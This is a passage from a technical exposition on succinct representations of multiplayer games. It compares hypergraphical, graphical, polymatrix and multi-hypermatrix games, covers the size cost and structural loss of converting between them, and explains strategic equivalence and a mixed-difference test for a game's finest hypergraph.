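If every group of four players is a hyperedge, the description is already longer than a single payoff table for all players, yet it covers only about a quarter of the dimensions of the space of games. Most of the entries are redundant because the tables overlap so much. Larger hyperedges increase coverage, but the description stays manageable only if the game has few groups that matter.

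Expected payoffs remain manageable to compute as long as the hyperedges are small. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden compute the expected payoff from each hyperedge by going through its table, then add the results. For a player in the two-level game, the calculation has 19 × 4 + 16 = 92 terms.

In several families of games, the hyperedges come from social groups. *Hypergraphical Clustering Games of Mis-Coordination* (2017) studies players who each choose a colour and care whether it differs from their peers' colours. Its example is people who want to live near friends from their various circles but stand out in their profession. For two players, differing has only one meaning, but in a group of three it could mean that all three colours differ or that one player differs from the other two. A payoff table for the whole group can represent either rule.

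In *Synchronisation Games on Hypergraphs*, Simon and Wojtczak (2017) study games in which players are rewarded for coordinating in some groups and for doing the opposite in others, and prove that these games always have a pure Nash equilibrium. The reason is easiest to see when each hyperedge gives all its members the same payoff. Consider the sum of these payoffs, with each hyperedge counted once. If one player switches, only the hyperedges containing that player can change, so the sum changes by exactly as much as the player's own payoff. No player can therefore gain by switching from the profile with the highest sum, which makes it a pure Nash equilibrium. Ortiz uses the same argument for all hypergraphical games with equal payoffs inside each hyperedge.

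Aloisio's *Distance Hypergraph Polymatrix Coordination Games* departs from the basic definition by letting a player also benefit from games played among others nearby, at a discount that depends on distance. Writing such a game in Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's form would require adding the player to the hyperedges of those games, which would enlarge their tables.

### Finding a player's highest payoff

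Splitting a payoff into small tables can make it hard to find the most a player can earn. In a graphical game, a program only has to search the player's local table for the largest entry. Ortiz points out that when a payoff is a sum over hyperedges, finding its highest or lowest value is NP-hard in general.

Pairwise sums are an easy case. Fix player $p$'s action, take the best entry for that action from each neighbour's table and add them up. Repeat this for each of $p$'s actions and keep the largest total. As a formula, the highest payoff is

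$$\max_{a} \sum_{q \neq p} \max_{b}\; u_{pq}(a, b).$$

For a player with 20 neighbours and two actions, the program reads each of the 80 entries once. The method works because each neighbour's action appears in only one of $p$'s tables, so all the neighbours can take the actions that are best for $p$ at the same time.

Hyperedges of three players break this independence. Suppose players 2 to 6, each with two actions, stand in a ring, and player 1 shares a hyperedge with each of the five pairs of adjacent players. Player 1 earns one unit from a hyperedge when the two ring players in it choose different actions. The largest entry in each of player 1's five tables is 1, but player 1 can earn at most 4 in total, because the action must change an even number of times going once round the ring.

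The same construction works for any graph. Each point has a player, and each edge becomes a hyperedge containing player 1 and the two players at its ends. Player 1 receives one unit from the hyperedge if those two choose different actions. A choice of actions divides the points into those that play 0 and those that play 1, and player 1's payoff is the number of edges between the two sets. The highest possible payoff is the size of a maximum cut, the most edges that any division into two sets can separate. Finding a maximum cut is NP-hard, so finding player 1's highest payoff is too, even though each table has only eight entries. If player 1 receives the unit when the two actions match, finding the lowest payoff is NP-hard instead.

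The difficulty comes from the shorter description. For a graph of 100 points with three edges at each point, player 1's tables have 150 × 8 = 1,200 entries in total. A single table for player 1 and the other 100 players would have more than $10^{30}$ entries. Searching that table would count as efficient only because the input is so long.

This matters for approximate equilibria, because rescaling a player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 requires knowing the highest and lowest payoffs. For sums over hyperedges, Ortiz instead assumes that all players' payoffs are on a common scale, and uses the highest and lowest entries of each table separately. For the ring, adding up these entries gives a range of 0 to 5, although the true range is 0 to 4.

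In a proof about the best correlated equilibrium, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden assume that one can compute each player's highest payoff in polynomial time in any game of polynomial type. That is true of graphical and polymatrix games, but for hypergraphical games it would require a polynomial-time algorithm for maximum cut. Their hardness result for hypergraphical games still holds, because they carry it over from graphical games, where scanning one table is enough to find a player's highest payoff.

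In a polymatrix game, one player's highest possible payoff is easy to compute, but the highest total payoff can be hard to find. Take any graph, treat its vertices as players with the same two actions, and let the two players on each edge earn one unit each when their actions differ. A player's highest payoff is its number of neighbours. The highest total payoff is twice the size of a maximum cut, so finding it is NP-hard.

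## Converting graphical games into hypergraphical games and back

Graphical games and hypergraphical games can each describe every finite game, so any game written in one form can also be written in the other. One description may be far longer than the other, and features of the game that are obvious in one may be hard to see from the numbers in the other. The conversions are easiest to follow through a more general form that includes both.

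### Private lists of hyperedges

In a hypergraphical game, all the members of a hyperedge play its game, and each of them has a payoff table there. Ortiz relaxes this in what he calls graphical multi-hypermatrix games. Each player $p$ has a private list $\mathcal{C}_p$ of hyperedges. Every hyperedge $C$ on the list must contain $p$, and it comes with one local table $M_{p,C}$, which holds $p$'s payoffs and nobody else's. The payoff in the whole game is the sum

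$$u_p(s) = \sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}_p} M_{p,C}(s_C).$$

The other members of $C$ may or may not list $C$ themselves, and those who do have their own tables for it. Player $p$'s neighbourhood is the set of players who appear in at least one hyperedge on $p$'s list.

The representations of the earlier sections differ only in what they allow on the lists.

| Representation | What player $p$'s list contains |
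|---|---|
| Payoff table | One hyperedge with all the players in it |
| Graphical game | One hyperedge, $p$'s neighbourhood |
| Polymatrix game | The pair $\{p, q\}$ for every other player $q$ |
| Hypergraphical game | Every hyperedge of a common hypergraph that contains $p$ |

For hypergraphical games the lists have to agree with one another. If a hyperedge is on one member's list, it must be on every member's list, which Ortiz calls a symmetry property. Polymatrix games have this property too, since the pair $\{p, q\}$ is on both players' lists. Graphical games usually lack it. (Action-graph games, which also contain graphical games, generalise them in another direction and do not fit this table.)

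A multi-hypermatrix game needs one payoff entry for each combination of actions in each listed hyperedge, so its size is

$$\sum_{p} \sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}_p} m^{|C|}.$$

Ortiz argues that the class is more than a theoretical invention, noting that Yu and Berthod used such games in 1995 in their work on image labelling. They matched the equilibria of a game with the locally most probable labellings in a Markov network.

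*FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (Ortiz and Irfan, 2016) gives a five-player example small enough to convert by hand. The entries below assume that each player has two actions.

| Player | Hyperedges on the player's list | Payoff entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | 4 |
| 2 | {2, 5} | 4 |
| 3 | {3, 5} | 4 |
| 4 | {1, 4} and {4, 5} | 8 |
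| 5 | {1, 5} and {2, 3, 5} | 12 |

The total is 32. Ortiz and Irfan observe that this is not a graphical game, because players 4 and 5 each list two hyperedges. It is also not a polymatrix game, because {2, 3, 5} has three members, and it is not a hypergraphical game, because player 1 lists {1, 2} and player 2 does not.

These facts concern the description, and the same payoffs may well fit another form. Adding each player's tables together gives a directed graphical game with 4 + 4 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 36 entries, whatever numbers the tables contain. A polymatrix description is possible only for some numbers, because player 5's table for {2, 3, 5} would have to split into one part that depends on player 2 and another that depends on player 3.

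### Pooling the hyperedges and filling in zeros

In an appendix, Ortiz turns any multi-hypermatrix game into a hypergraphical one. The method has two steps:

1. Collect the hyperedges from all the lists into one hypergraph, writing each hyperedge once.
2. Go through the members of every hyperedge. If a member had the hyperedge on its list, keep its table. If not, give it a table of zeros.

Adding zeros does not change any player's payoff in any profile, so all the equilibria stay the same, including the approximate and correlated ones.

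In the five-player game, pooling produces six pairs and one group of three. Each group needs one table per member, for a total of 6 × 2 + 3 = 15 tables. Seven of these come from the original lists, and the other eight contain only zeros. The description grows from 32 entries to 72.

Some of that growth is easy to avoid. The pairs {2, 5} and {3, 5} both lie inside {2, 3, 5}, where players 2 and 3 have tables of zeros. We can copy player 2's payoffs from {2, 5} into its table for {2, 3, 5}, writing each number once for each of player 3's actions, and do the same for player 3. We can then drop both pairs, which reduces the total to 56. Ortiz's procedure does not include this step, but it is useful whenever one hyperedge contains another.

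The same two steps apply to a graphical game. Each player $p$ lists a single hyperedge, its neighbourhood $N(p)$, so the pooled hypergraph has one hyperedge for each distinct neighbourhood in the graph. Player $p$ keeps its table in $N(p)$, and its neighbours receive zeros there unless they have the same neighbourhood.

For twenty players in a line with two actions each, the graphical game has 18 tables of eight entries and two tables of four entries for the players at the ends, or 152 entries in total. The hypergraphical version has 18 hyperedges of three players and two of two players, so it needs 18 × 3 × 8 + 2 × 2 × 4 = 448 entries. Nearly two thirds of these are zeros added during the conversion.

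The conversion adds all-zero tables unless all neighbours have identical neighbourhoods. In that case, the graph splits into separate groups, with an edge between every two players in the same group and no edges between groups, so the game consists of several unrelated games.

### Recognising a graphical game inside a hypergraphical one

Conversely, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden say that a hypergraphical game is a graphical game if every player has nonzero payoffs in only one hyperedge and these hyperedges have "a certain symmetry property". Their graphs are undirected, so they need the property that if $q$ belongs to $p$'s hyperedge, then $p$ belongs to $q$'s.

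This symmetry is different from Ortiz's. If A, B and C form a line, A's hyperedge is {A, B} and B's is {A, B, C}. A and B belong to each other's hyperedges, as an undirected graph requires. But {A, B, C} is not on A's list of hyperedges, so Ortiz's condition fails. To satisfy it, the conversion has to give A a table of zeros for that group.

Applying Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's test requires checking the payoffs in the tables, not only the hypergraph, because the word "nonzero" refers to the payoffs. The converted line of twenty players passes the test, but it generally fails if we keep the hypergraph and replace the zeros with other numbers.

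A hypergraphical game that fails the test may still have a graphical description on a small graph. For example, a coordination game on a line, described as a polymatrix game, fails because every player except the two at the ends has nonzero payoffs in two hyperedges. Adding each of these players' two tables gives a graphical game on the same line. The test identifies the hypergraphical games that one can read as graphical games without arithmetic.

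### One player who depends on ten others

The number of zeros grows with the size of the hyperedges. For example, suppose a concert has an organiser and ten musicians. The organiser either goes ahead or cancels, and each musician either turns up or stays at home. Each musician's payoff depends only on their own choice. The organiser's profit depends on the full combination of musicians who turn up, since a drummer, for instance, is worth little without a bassist.

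In a directed graphical game, the organiser needs a table of $2^{11}$ = 2,048 entries and the ten musicians need two entries each, for a total of 2,068. An undirected graph makes the organiser a neighbour of every musician, which doubles the size of each musician's table and raises the total to 2,088.

The pooled hypergraph has one hyperedge with all eleven players and ten hyperedges with a single musician in each. Every player needs a table for the large hyperedge, which takes 11 × 2,048 = 22,528 entries, as many as the full payoff table of the game. The single-player hyperedges add 20 more, so following the two steps exactly gives a description longer than the full table. We can remove the 20 extra entries by copying the musicians' payoffs into their tables of zeros for the large hyperedge, which makes the description the same length as the full table.

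If the organiser's payoff cannot be written as a sum of smaller tables, no other conversion can produce a smaller game. As in the parity example, a table that leaves out a player adds nothing to the signed total of the payoffs. So if the organiser's signed total is not zero, some hyperedge must contain all eleven players. Each player in a hyperedge must have a table for it, so the smallest possible size is 22,528.

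The size of the hypergraphical game therefore depends on how the musicians' effects combine. If each musician added a fixed amount to the profit whenever the concert went ahead, ten pairs would be enough. The hypergraphical game would then have 10 × 8 = 80 entries, compared with 2,068 in the graphical game.

### How much does the conversion lose?

Ortiz sees a significant loss of expressive power in this conversion but doesn't illustrate or measure it. Whether he is right depends on what "expressive power" means. If it means the range of games that can be represented, nothing is lost, because the conversion works for every multi-hypermatrix game.

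The loss in size has a simple bound. Before the conversion, at least one player has a table for each hyperedge $C$. Afterwards there are $|C|$ tables of the same size. The description therefore grows at most by a factor of $c$, the number of players in the largest hyperedge. A table for $c$ players has at least $2^c$ entries, so if the original description has $N$ entries in total, then

$$2^c \le N, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c \le \log_2 N,$$

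and the new description has at most $N \log_2 N$ entries. The concert comes close to this limit. It grows by a factor of 10.9, and the logarithm of 2,068 is just over 11. A description with a million entries cannot contain a hyperedge with more than 19 players, so it grows at most nineteenfold.

The overhead is even lower with smaller hyperedges. The game with nineteen firms and the regulator with a mandate to be strict needed 78 entries as a directed graphical game and 1,048,652 as an undirected one. As a hypergraphical game it has nineteen pairs and 152 entries, since the regulator's own payoff fits into one of its otherwise empty tables. Even with its unnecessary zeros, the hypergraphical game is thousands of times smaller than the standard, undirected graphical game.

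The comparison with the full payoff table also makes the concert example look worse than it is, because the organiser's neighbourhood is the whole game. With a hundred separate concerts and 1,100 players in total, the directed graphical game has 206,800 entries and the hypergraphical game has 2,252,800, while the full payoff table would have at least 10^300.

#### Translation as a yardstick

For coalitional games, Greco and colleagues call one representation at least as expressive and succinct as another if a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any description in the second into an equivalent one in the first. Two descriptions are equivalent if every group of players has the same worth in both. For the games here, the natural counterpart is that every player has the same payoff in every profile.

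By this standard, multi-hypermatrix games and hypergraphical games are equally expressive. The zero-table conversion turns any multi-hypermatrix game into a hypergraphical game, and every hypergraphical game is already a multi-hypermatrix game. Ortiz compares his conversion with writing out a graphical game as a payoff table, but the two differ sharply by this standard, because writing out the table can take exponential time, whereas filling in the zeros adds at most a logarithmic factor.

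Such translations are useful because they let us apply results about one representation to another. For games described by weighted graphs, it is known to be hard to decide whether the players can share their joint worth so that no group would do better on its own. Greco and colleagues conclude that this problem is just as hard in every representation into which an algorithm can translate those graphs in polynomial time. Otherwise, we could solve the problem efficiently for the graphs by translating them and applying the efficient method for the richer representation.

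Algorithms for hypergraphical games can also be used on multi-hypermatrix games by converting them. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden have a polynomial-time method for finding a correlated equilibrium of a hypergraphical game. Ortiz notes that such a method also exists for multi-hypermatrix games. His own conversion provides a short proof, since one can fill in the zeros and run the existing method without losing anything important for this purpose.

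This measure is coarse, however. It leaves out a factor of eleven, which may determine whether a game fits in a computer's memory, and it doesn't show whether a translation preserves the game's structure. Greco and colleagues can transfer results about graphs of small treewidth from one representation to another only because their translation turns each edge into one rule and leaves the graph unchanged.

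#### Who is affected

Two players share a hyperedge in the pooled hypergraph exactly when they appeared together on somebody's list. A method that depends only on these pairs, such as one that uses the treewidth of the graph they form, therefore works as well after the conversion as before.

The pooled hypergraph no longer shows whose payoffs a group affects. A pair could have come from either player's list or from both, which makes three possibilities. A group of three could have come from the lists of any one, any two or all three of its players, which makes seven. The hypergraph of the five-player game has six pairs and one group of three, so there are $3^6 \times 7$ = 5,103 ways to assign its hyperedges to players' lists, one of which gives Ortiz and Irfan's game.

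This can make useful conclusions impossible to draw. The arrows from the regulator to the firms form no cycle, so the game must have a pure equilibrium. The pooled hypergraph shows only that the regulator and each firm share a pair. If the regulator instead gained from strictness only when firms cut corners, the hypergraph would be the same, but the game could lack a pure equilibrium. So the hypergraph alone is not enough to prove that one exists.

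It can also slow down an algorithm that takes its neighbourhoods from the hypergraph. One of Ortiz's methods for approximate equilibria rounds all probabilities to a grid. For each player, it then lists the combinations of rounded strategies in the neighbourhood and records which ones leave the player within $\epsilon$ of its best payoff. Each list has on the order of $(mk/\epsilon)^{mk}$ entries, where $k$ is the size of the neighbourhood.

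In a line of players with two actions each, $k$ is 3. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives $60^6$, or about 47 billion. In the converted game, most players share hyperedges with the two nearest players on each side, so $k$ appears to be 5 and the formula gives $100^{10}$, which is $10^{20}$. The conversion makes the description almost three times as long and multiplies the work by about two billion.

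A program can avoid this problem by reading through the tables once, discarding those that contain only zeros, and working out the true neighbourhoods from the rest. But no program can recover the reason for the zeros. A table of zeros may mean that the group cannot affect the player, or only that the payoffs happen to be zero in this instance.

The distinction matters to someone who wants to write down a game's structure before estimating its payoffs, or to prove something about all games with a given structure. For example, a concert promoter may know that the musicians care only about their own choices long before knowing how much any line-up would earn. Once the payoffs are fixed, the distinction has no effect on the game.

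Ortiz is therefore right that the conversion loses practically useful information about which players each group affects. But calling this a loss of "expressive power" is misleading, because the hypergraphical description covers the same games with a moderate increase in size.

### Marking a table as absent

An obvious remedy is to omit the tables of zeros and mark whether each member of a hyperedge has a table there. The concert has one hyperedge with eleven members and ten with one member each, so it needs 21 marks. The number of payoff entries returns to 2,068.

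But these marks carry the same information as the private lists. The hyperedges in which player $p$ has a table make up $\mathcal{C}_p$, and we can restore the marks from the lists. A hypergraphical game with marks is therefore a multi-hypermatrix game. (Arditti and colleagues use arrows for the same purpose in their forward directed hypergraphs.) The marks remove the overhead by dropping the requirement that defines hypergraphical games. Whether the result is a repaired version of the old representation or a new one is a question of naming, and the small size of the change suggests that the two were never very different.

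Another way to save the space is to omit individual numbers. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden mention "sparse games", in which the description lists some payoffs and the rest are zero by default, and they note that their algorithms for correlated equilibria also work for these games. Applying the same convention inside each hyperedge removes the musicians' 20,480 zeros. Each remaining number then needs a label identifying its profile, which slightly reduces the saving.

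Omitting zeros is less robust than marking missing tables. Suppose the organiser breaks even in nearly all of the 2,048 profiles and loses 10 in a few, so the list of nonzero payoffs is short. Researchers often rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1 before looking for approximate equilibria. Breaking even then becomes 1 and losing 10 becomes 0, so almost every entry is nonzero, although the players' incentives have not changed. A mark showing that the musicians have no table in the group remains valid on any scale.

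### From small games back to joint tables

To convert a hypergraphical game into a graphical one, we give each player one joint payoff table covering the player and everyone who shares a hyperedge with it. Each entry is the sum of the matching entries in the player's tables for its individual hyperedges.

In a polymatrix game with twenty players and two actions each, where every player interacts with every other, each player has 19 tables of four entries. Converting the game to graphical form replaces each player's tables with a single table of $2^{20}$ entries, each the sum of 19 numbers, because every player's neighbourhood is the whole population. The description grows from 1,520 entries to 20,971,520, a factor of nearly 14,000.

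No better method exists if all the players really affect one another, because the neighbourhoods then determine the size of the graphical game. So no polynomial-time algorithm can translate polymatrix games into graphical games in general. Unlike most claims of this sort in complexity theory, this one doesn't rest on an unproved assumption such as P being different from NP, because just writing down the graphical game takes exponential time.

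By Greco and colleagues' measure, hypergraphical games are therefore strictly more expressive than graphical games, even though both can represent every finite game. Graphical and polymatrix games are not comparable, because polymatrix games cannot express the parity payoff and graphical games cannot express a large polymatrix game in reasonable space.

The conversion greatly increases the size of the description only when neighbourhoods are large. If everyone has two actions, a player with three neighbours needs 12 entries in pairwise tables and 16 in a joint table. A player with seven neighbours needs 28 and 256. For twenty players in a line, the polymatrix game and the graphical game both have 152 entries. If the number of actions is fixed and the neighbourhoods grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of players, the conversion stays polynomial.

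#### What the joint table settles

The joint table has an advantage that goes beyond the ease of scanning it for a player's highest payoff. For a given game and a given neighbourhood, there is only one such table, whereas the small tables can look very different without any change in the payoffs. An example from Ortiz and Irfan, with numbers filled in, makes this vivid. Player 1 has two actions and plays a two-player game against each of players 2, 3 and 4. These are player 1's payoffs:

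| Player 1's action, other player's action | Against player 2 | Against player 3 | Against player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 21 | −10 | −10 |
| 1, 2 | 20.9 | −10.1 | −10.1 |
| 2, 1 | −19.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 2, 2 | −20 | 10 | 10 |

The large numbers cancel in the total, so the three other players have exactly the same influence, even though player 2 seems to matter most and the other two seem to pull in the opposite direction. If player 1 chooses action 1, the total is 1 minus 0.1 for each other player who chooses action 2. If player 1 chooses action 2, the total is 0.1 for each other player who chooses action 1. The total always lies between 0 and 1.

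Ortiz and Irfan use the example to argue that an algorithm would lose generality if it required every small table to stay within a narrow range. No rescaling would bring the tables above into such a range. But three identical tables with the entries 1/3, 7/30, 1/10 and 0, in the order of the rows, produce the same totals and stay between 0 and 1/3. The problem therefore comes from the particular split into small tables, not from the payoffs, and one is free to choose another split. Both splits give the same joint table of 16 entries.

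#### Why a round trip does not lead home

The same cancellation makes the conversion impossible to undo, because the sums in the joint table don't show which of the many possible splits they came from. Arditti and colleagues stress that the parts of a sum can be reassembled in various ways, some much more compact than others. Finding the most compact one is a separate problem.

Converting a hypergraphical game into a graphical game and back can lose the compact description. If we convert the twenty-player polymatrix game into a graphical game and then apply Ortiz's two steps, all twenty neighbourhoods are the same set. Pooling them gives a single hyperedge containing every player, and no player needs a table of zeros. The result is the full payoff table instead of the 1,520 numbers we began with.

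Converting a graphical game into a hypergraphical game and back can also make it larger if the conversion back relies only on the hyperedges and ignores which payoffs are zero. In the earlier example of twenty players in a line, the graphical game has 152 entries, and each player's neighbourhood reaches one place to either side. After pooling, players two places apart share a hyperedge. Joining all players who share a hyperedge extends the neighbourhoods to two places on either side, and the new graphical game has 560 entries.

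Another round trip extends the reach to four places, and the next three extend it to eight, sixteen and thirty-two. After five round trips every player is a neighbour of every other, and the description has 20,971,520 entries, although the payoffs have not changed. Checking for tables of zeros at each stage would have prevented all this growth.

### The conversions side by side

The table lists the conversions that leave the players, their actions and all payoffs unchanged. (Other conversions change the players and preserve only the equilibria.) Graphical games are directed here, and "size" means the number of payoff entries.

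| Conversion | Coverage | Size | Visible structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical, polymatrix or hypergraphical to multi-hypermatrix | Every game | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Multi-hypermatrix to hypergraphical | Every game | Grows at most by the size of the largest hyperedge, which is at most $\log_2 N$ | No longer shows which members a group affects |
| Graphical to hypergraphical | Every game | Grows at most by a factor of $k$; in the concert, from 2,068 to 22,528 | No longer shows whose neighbourhood each hyperedge is |
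| Hypergraphical or polymatrix to graphical | Every game | Can grow exponentially; with twenty players, from 1,520 to 20,971,520 | No longer shows the groups or that their effects add up |
| Graphical to polymatrix | Only games whose payoffs are sums of pairwise terms | Can shrink exponentially | Newly shows that the neighbours' effects are separate |
| Any of these to the payoff table | Every game | Can grow exponentially | No longer shows who affects whom |

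## Finding the smallest hypergraph for a game, and approximating games that have none

A player's payoffs can be split into local tables in many ways, and some of them make the game look more complex than it is. Large entries can cancel out, as they did in Ortiz and Irfan's example, and a joint table for ten players may equal the sum of nine small ones. In *On the Separability of Functions and Games*, Arditti and colleagues show that every game has exactly one finest grouping of its players and give a test that finds it. Their result concerns the players' incentives, so it ignores any part of a payoff that cannot affect a decision.

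### Strategic equivalence

Two games with the same players and actions are strategically equivalent if every player's gain from changing action is the same in both. If $u_p$ and $v_p$ are player $p$'s payoffs in the two games, this means that

$$u_p(s) - v_p(s) = c_p(s_{-p}),$$

where $c_p$ can be any function of the other players' actions. Player $p$ receives $c_p$ whatever it does, so Arditti and colleagues call such a term non-strategic.

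The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can remove. Suppose two firms each decide whether to advertise. Advertising raises a firm's own payoff by 1 and lowers its rival's by 2.

| | refrain | advertise |
|---|---|---|
| **refrain** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **advertise** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Advertising raises each firm's payoff by 1, whatever the other firm does. The game is therefore strategically equivalent to one in which a firm earns 1/2 for advertising and −1/2 for refraining, regardless of what its rival does. Describing the original game requires an edge between the firms and eight payoff entries, while the equivalent game requires only four entries and no edge.

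Strategically equivalent games have the same Nash and correlated equilibria, and the same $\epsilon$-Nash equilibria for every $\epsilon$. In both games here, the only equilibrium is for both firms to advertise. But in the first game both firms would be better off if neither advertised, and in the second they would be worse off.

One can find the simpler game by normalising. For each choice of the other players' actions, subtract the average of player $p$'s payoffs over its own $m$ actions:

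$$\bar u_p(s) = u_p(s) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a} u_p(a, s_{-p}).$$

If the rival refrains, a firm's payoffs are 2 and 3, which average 2.5. If the rival advertises, they are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Subtracting each average from its two payoffs gives −1/2 and 1/2 in both cases.

In *Graphical Games and Decomposition*, Arditti and colleagues prove that the normalised game has the smallest graph of all the games strategically equivalent to it. If player $q$ does not affect $p$'s payoff in one of these games, $q$ does not affect the average either, so $q$ does not affect the normalised payoff. All the equivalent games have the same normalised version, so every edge in its graph appears in all of their graphs. But giving each player a tiny bonus that depends on everyone else's actions produces an equivalent game whose graph joins every pair of players.

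*Decomposition of games*, by Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues, also counts games as equivalent when they differ by duplicate strategies or positive affine changes of payoff, such as measuring one firm's profit in cents. A change of units preserves the exact equilibria but changes the value of $\epsilon$.

### One finest hypergraph

A hypergraph fits a payoff function if the function is a sum of tables, one for each hyperedge, each depending only on the actions of the players in its hyperedge. One hypergraph is finer than another if each of its hyperedges lies inside a hyperedge of the other. We can drop any hyperedge that lies inside another in the same hypergraph, because its table can be added to the larger one's.

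Two hypergraphs can both fit a function without either being finer than the other. For example, suppose that a payoff $f$ for four players has two decompositions:

$$f = a(s_1, s_2, s_3) + b(s_3, s_4) = c(s_1, s_2) + d(s_2, s_3, s_4).$$

It might seem that we have to choose between them, but together they imply a third that is finer than both. Solving for $a$ gives $a = c + d - b$. The left side does not depend on $s_4$, so the right side keeps its value if we fix $s_4$ at some action, say 0. Substituting the result into the first decomposition gives

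$$f = c(s_1, s_2) + d(s_2, s_3, 0) + \left[\,b(s_3, s_4) - b(s_3, 0)\,\right].$$

The new hyperedges are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, which are overlaps between the hyperedges of the two original hypergraphs.

Arditti and colleagues prove that such overlaps always fit. With larger hypergraphs, the substitution can leave terms that belong to overlaps within the first hypergraph, as $b(s_3, 0)$ does here. Repeating the substitution shrinks these terms until they all lie within the new hyperedges. A finite set of players has finitely many hypergraphs, so overlapping all those that fit gives the unique finest one that fits.

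For a game, they apply this theorem to each player's normalised payoff, which gives every player a private list of hyperedges, as in a multi-hypermatrix game. No strategically equivalent game has finer lists. They call the collection of lists a forward directed hypergraph, because each hyperedge points from one player to the group that affects it. Pooling the lists gives the finest ordinary hypergraph for the game. If a player belongs to a pooled hyperedge that was not on their own list, their table for it contains only zeros.

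The finest hypergraph is unique, but its tables are not. It also does not always give the shortest description. In the four-player example, all three decompositions have 12 entries if everyone has two actions. But if player 1's finest hyperedges are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4}, their tables need 24 entries, while a single table for all four players needs 16. The finest hypergraph gives the most information about which players matter jointly, but merging some of its hyperedges may save memory.

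### The mixed-difference test

The existence proof does not give a practical way to find the hypergraph, because it assumes that one already knows all the decompositions. Arditti and colleagues therefore use mixed differences. For a group of two players, choose two actions for each, $s_1$ and $t_1$ for player 1 and $s_2$ and $t_2$ for player 2, and calculate

$$f(s_1, s_2) - f(s_1, t_2) - f(t_1, s_2) + f(t_1, t_2),$$

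with everyone else's actions fixed. For a larger group, each member contributes one such subtraction, so a group of three has eight terms. The signed total that ruled out a polymatrix form for the parity payoff was a mixed difference for three players.

As in that example, any term that leaves out a member of the group cancels. Conversely, if a group's mixed difference is zero for every choice of actions, $f$ is a sum of terms that each leave out at least one member. For two players this is a matter of rearranging the formula. If we hold $t_1$ and $t_2$ fixed, then

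$$f(s_1, s_2) = f(s_1, t_2) + f(t_1, s_2) - f(t_1, t_2),$$

and no term on the right depends on both $s_1$ and $s_2$.

The algorithm starts with one hyperedge that contains all the players. If a hyperedge's mixed difference is always zero, the algorithm replaces it with the smaller hyperedges that each leave out one member, and drops any that lie inside another hyperedge. It stops when every remaining hyperedge has a mixed difference that is sometimes nonzero. To find a player's list in a game, we keep only the hyperedges that contain the player, since the rest are non-strategic.

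For example, suppose a café decides whether to open on Sundays. Its payoff depends on whether the museum next door is open, whether the bus runs and whether a rival café is open. In the top row, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Museum, bus, rival | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Café open | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
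| Gain from opening | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |

The last row already contains the subtraction for the café, so only the other players' subtractions remain.

1. For all four players, the mixed difference is 1 − 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 + 3 − 3 + 1 = 0. The algorithm replaces the hyperedge with three groups, the café with each pair of the others.
2. For the café, museum and bus, with the rival closed, the mixed difference is 3 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 4, so this group stays.
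3. For the café, museum and rival, it is −3 + 1 + 3 − 1 = 0 without a bus and 1 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 0 with one. The algorithm replaces this group with two pairs. It drops the café and museum, which lie inside the group from step 2, and keeps the café and rival.
4. The café, bus and rival also give 0 in both cases, and their replacement adds nothing new.
5. For the café and rival, the mixed difference is −3 + 1 = −2, so this pair stays.

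The café's list has two hyperedges, {café, museum, bus} and {café, rival}, with 12 entries instead of 16. The gain from opening is −1, plus 4 if the museum is open and the bus runs, minus 2 if the rival is open. The museum and the bus share a hyperedge because visitors need both, while the rival is in a separate one because it takes away the same number of customers regardless of the museum and the bus.

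The 2 in the first row might be a bonus that the café's landlord pays when the other three players are all active. It depends on all three at once, so an exact description of the payoffs would need a table covering all four players. The café receives the bonus whether or not it opens, so the bonus cancels out of the gains.

#### What the test costs

If the payoffs are given as a full table, the test has to read all of it. Changing a single entry by 1 changes the mixed difference for the whole set of players by 1, so a program that skips an entry cannot determine whether the largest hyperedge can be split.

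Finding the smallest hypergraph requires little beyond reading the table. With two actions per player, the procedure starts with the list of a player's gains. It then takes the other players one at a time, and subtracts each entry in which that player chooses 0 from the matching entry in which it chooses 1. This leaves one number for each group of other players, and the hyperedges are the groups with nonzero numbers that are not contained in a larger such group. For the café, the procedure gives −1, 4 and −2, the numbers in the formula for its gain. With twenty players, the table has nearly 21 million entries and the procedure takes about 110 million subtractions in total, which a laptop can easily do.

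If the game already has local tables, a program can apply the procedure to each table separately and add up the numbers for each group. The work then grows exponentially only with the size of the largest local table. In Ortiz and Irfan's example of cancelling tables, this shows that player 1 loses 0.7 by switching from the first action to the second, whatever players 2, 3 and 4 do. So, up to strategic equivalence, none of those three players influences player 1.

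Symmetry can make the calculation much shorter. If a function depends only on how many of $n$ players choose 1, and $g(k)$ is its value when $k$ of them do, then Arditti and colleagues calculate the mixed difference as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} (-1)^{n-k} g(k).$$

In the public good game with ladders, a player who buys gains 0.6 if no neighbour buys and loses 0.4 otherwise. The formula gives 1 or −1 for any number of neighbours, so the neighbourhood can never be split. Describing the payoffs of a player with nine neighbours therefore takes the whole table of 1,024 entries, even if the description only has to be strategically equivalent to the original game.

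The test also shows that a claim in the same paper needs a condition. Arditti and colleagues state that in the two-level coordination game, where players earn a bonus for agreeing with all their close collaborators, each player's circle of collaborators is a hyperedge of the minimal hypergraph. With two actions, this holds only if the number of collaborators is odd, as in the teams of four considered earlier. In a team of three, a player who switches from 0 to 1 loses the bonus if both teammates play 0, gains it if both play 1, and neither gains nor loses it if they differ. Each teammate who plays 1 therefore raises the gain from switching by one bonus, so two-player games are enough to represent the bonus.

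### Potential games and Markov random fields

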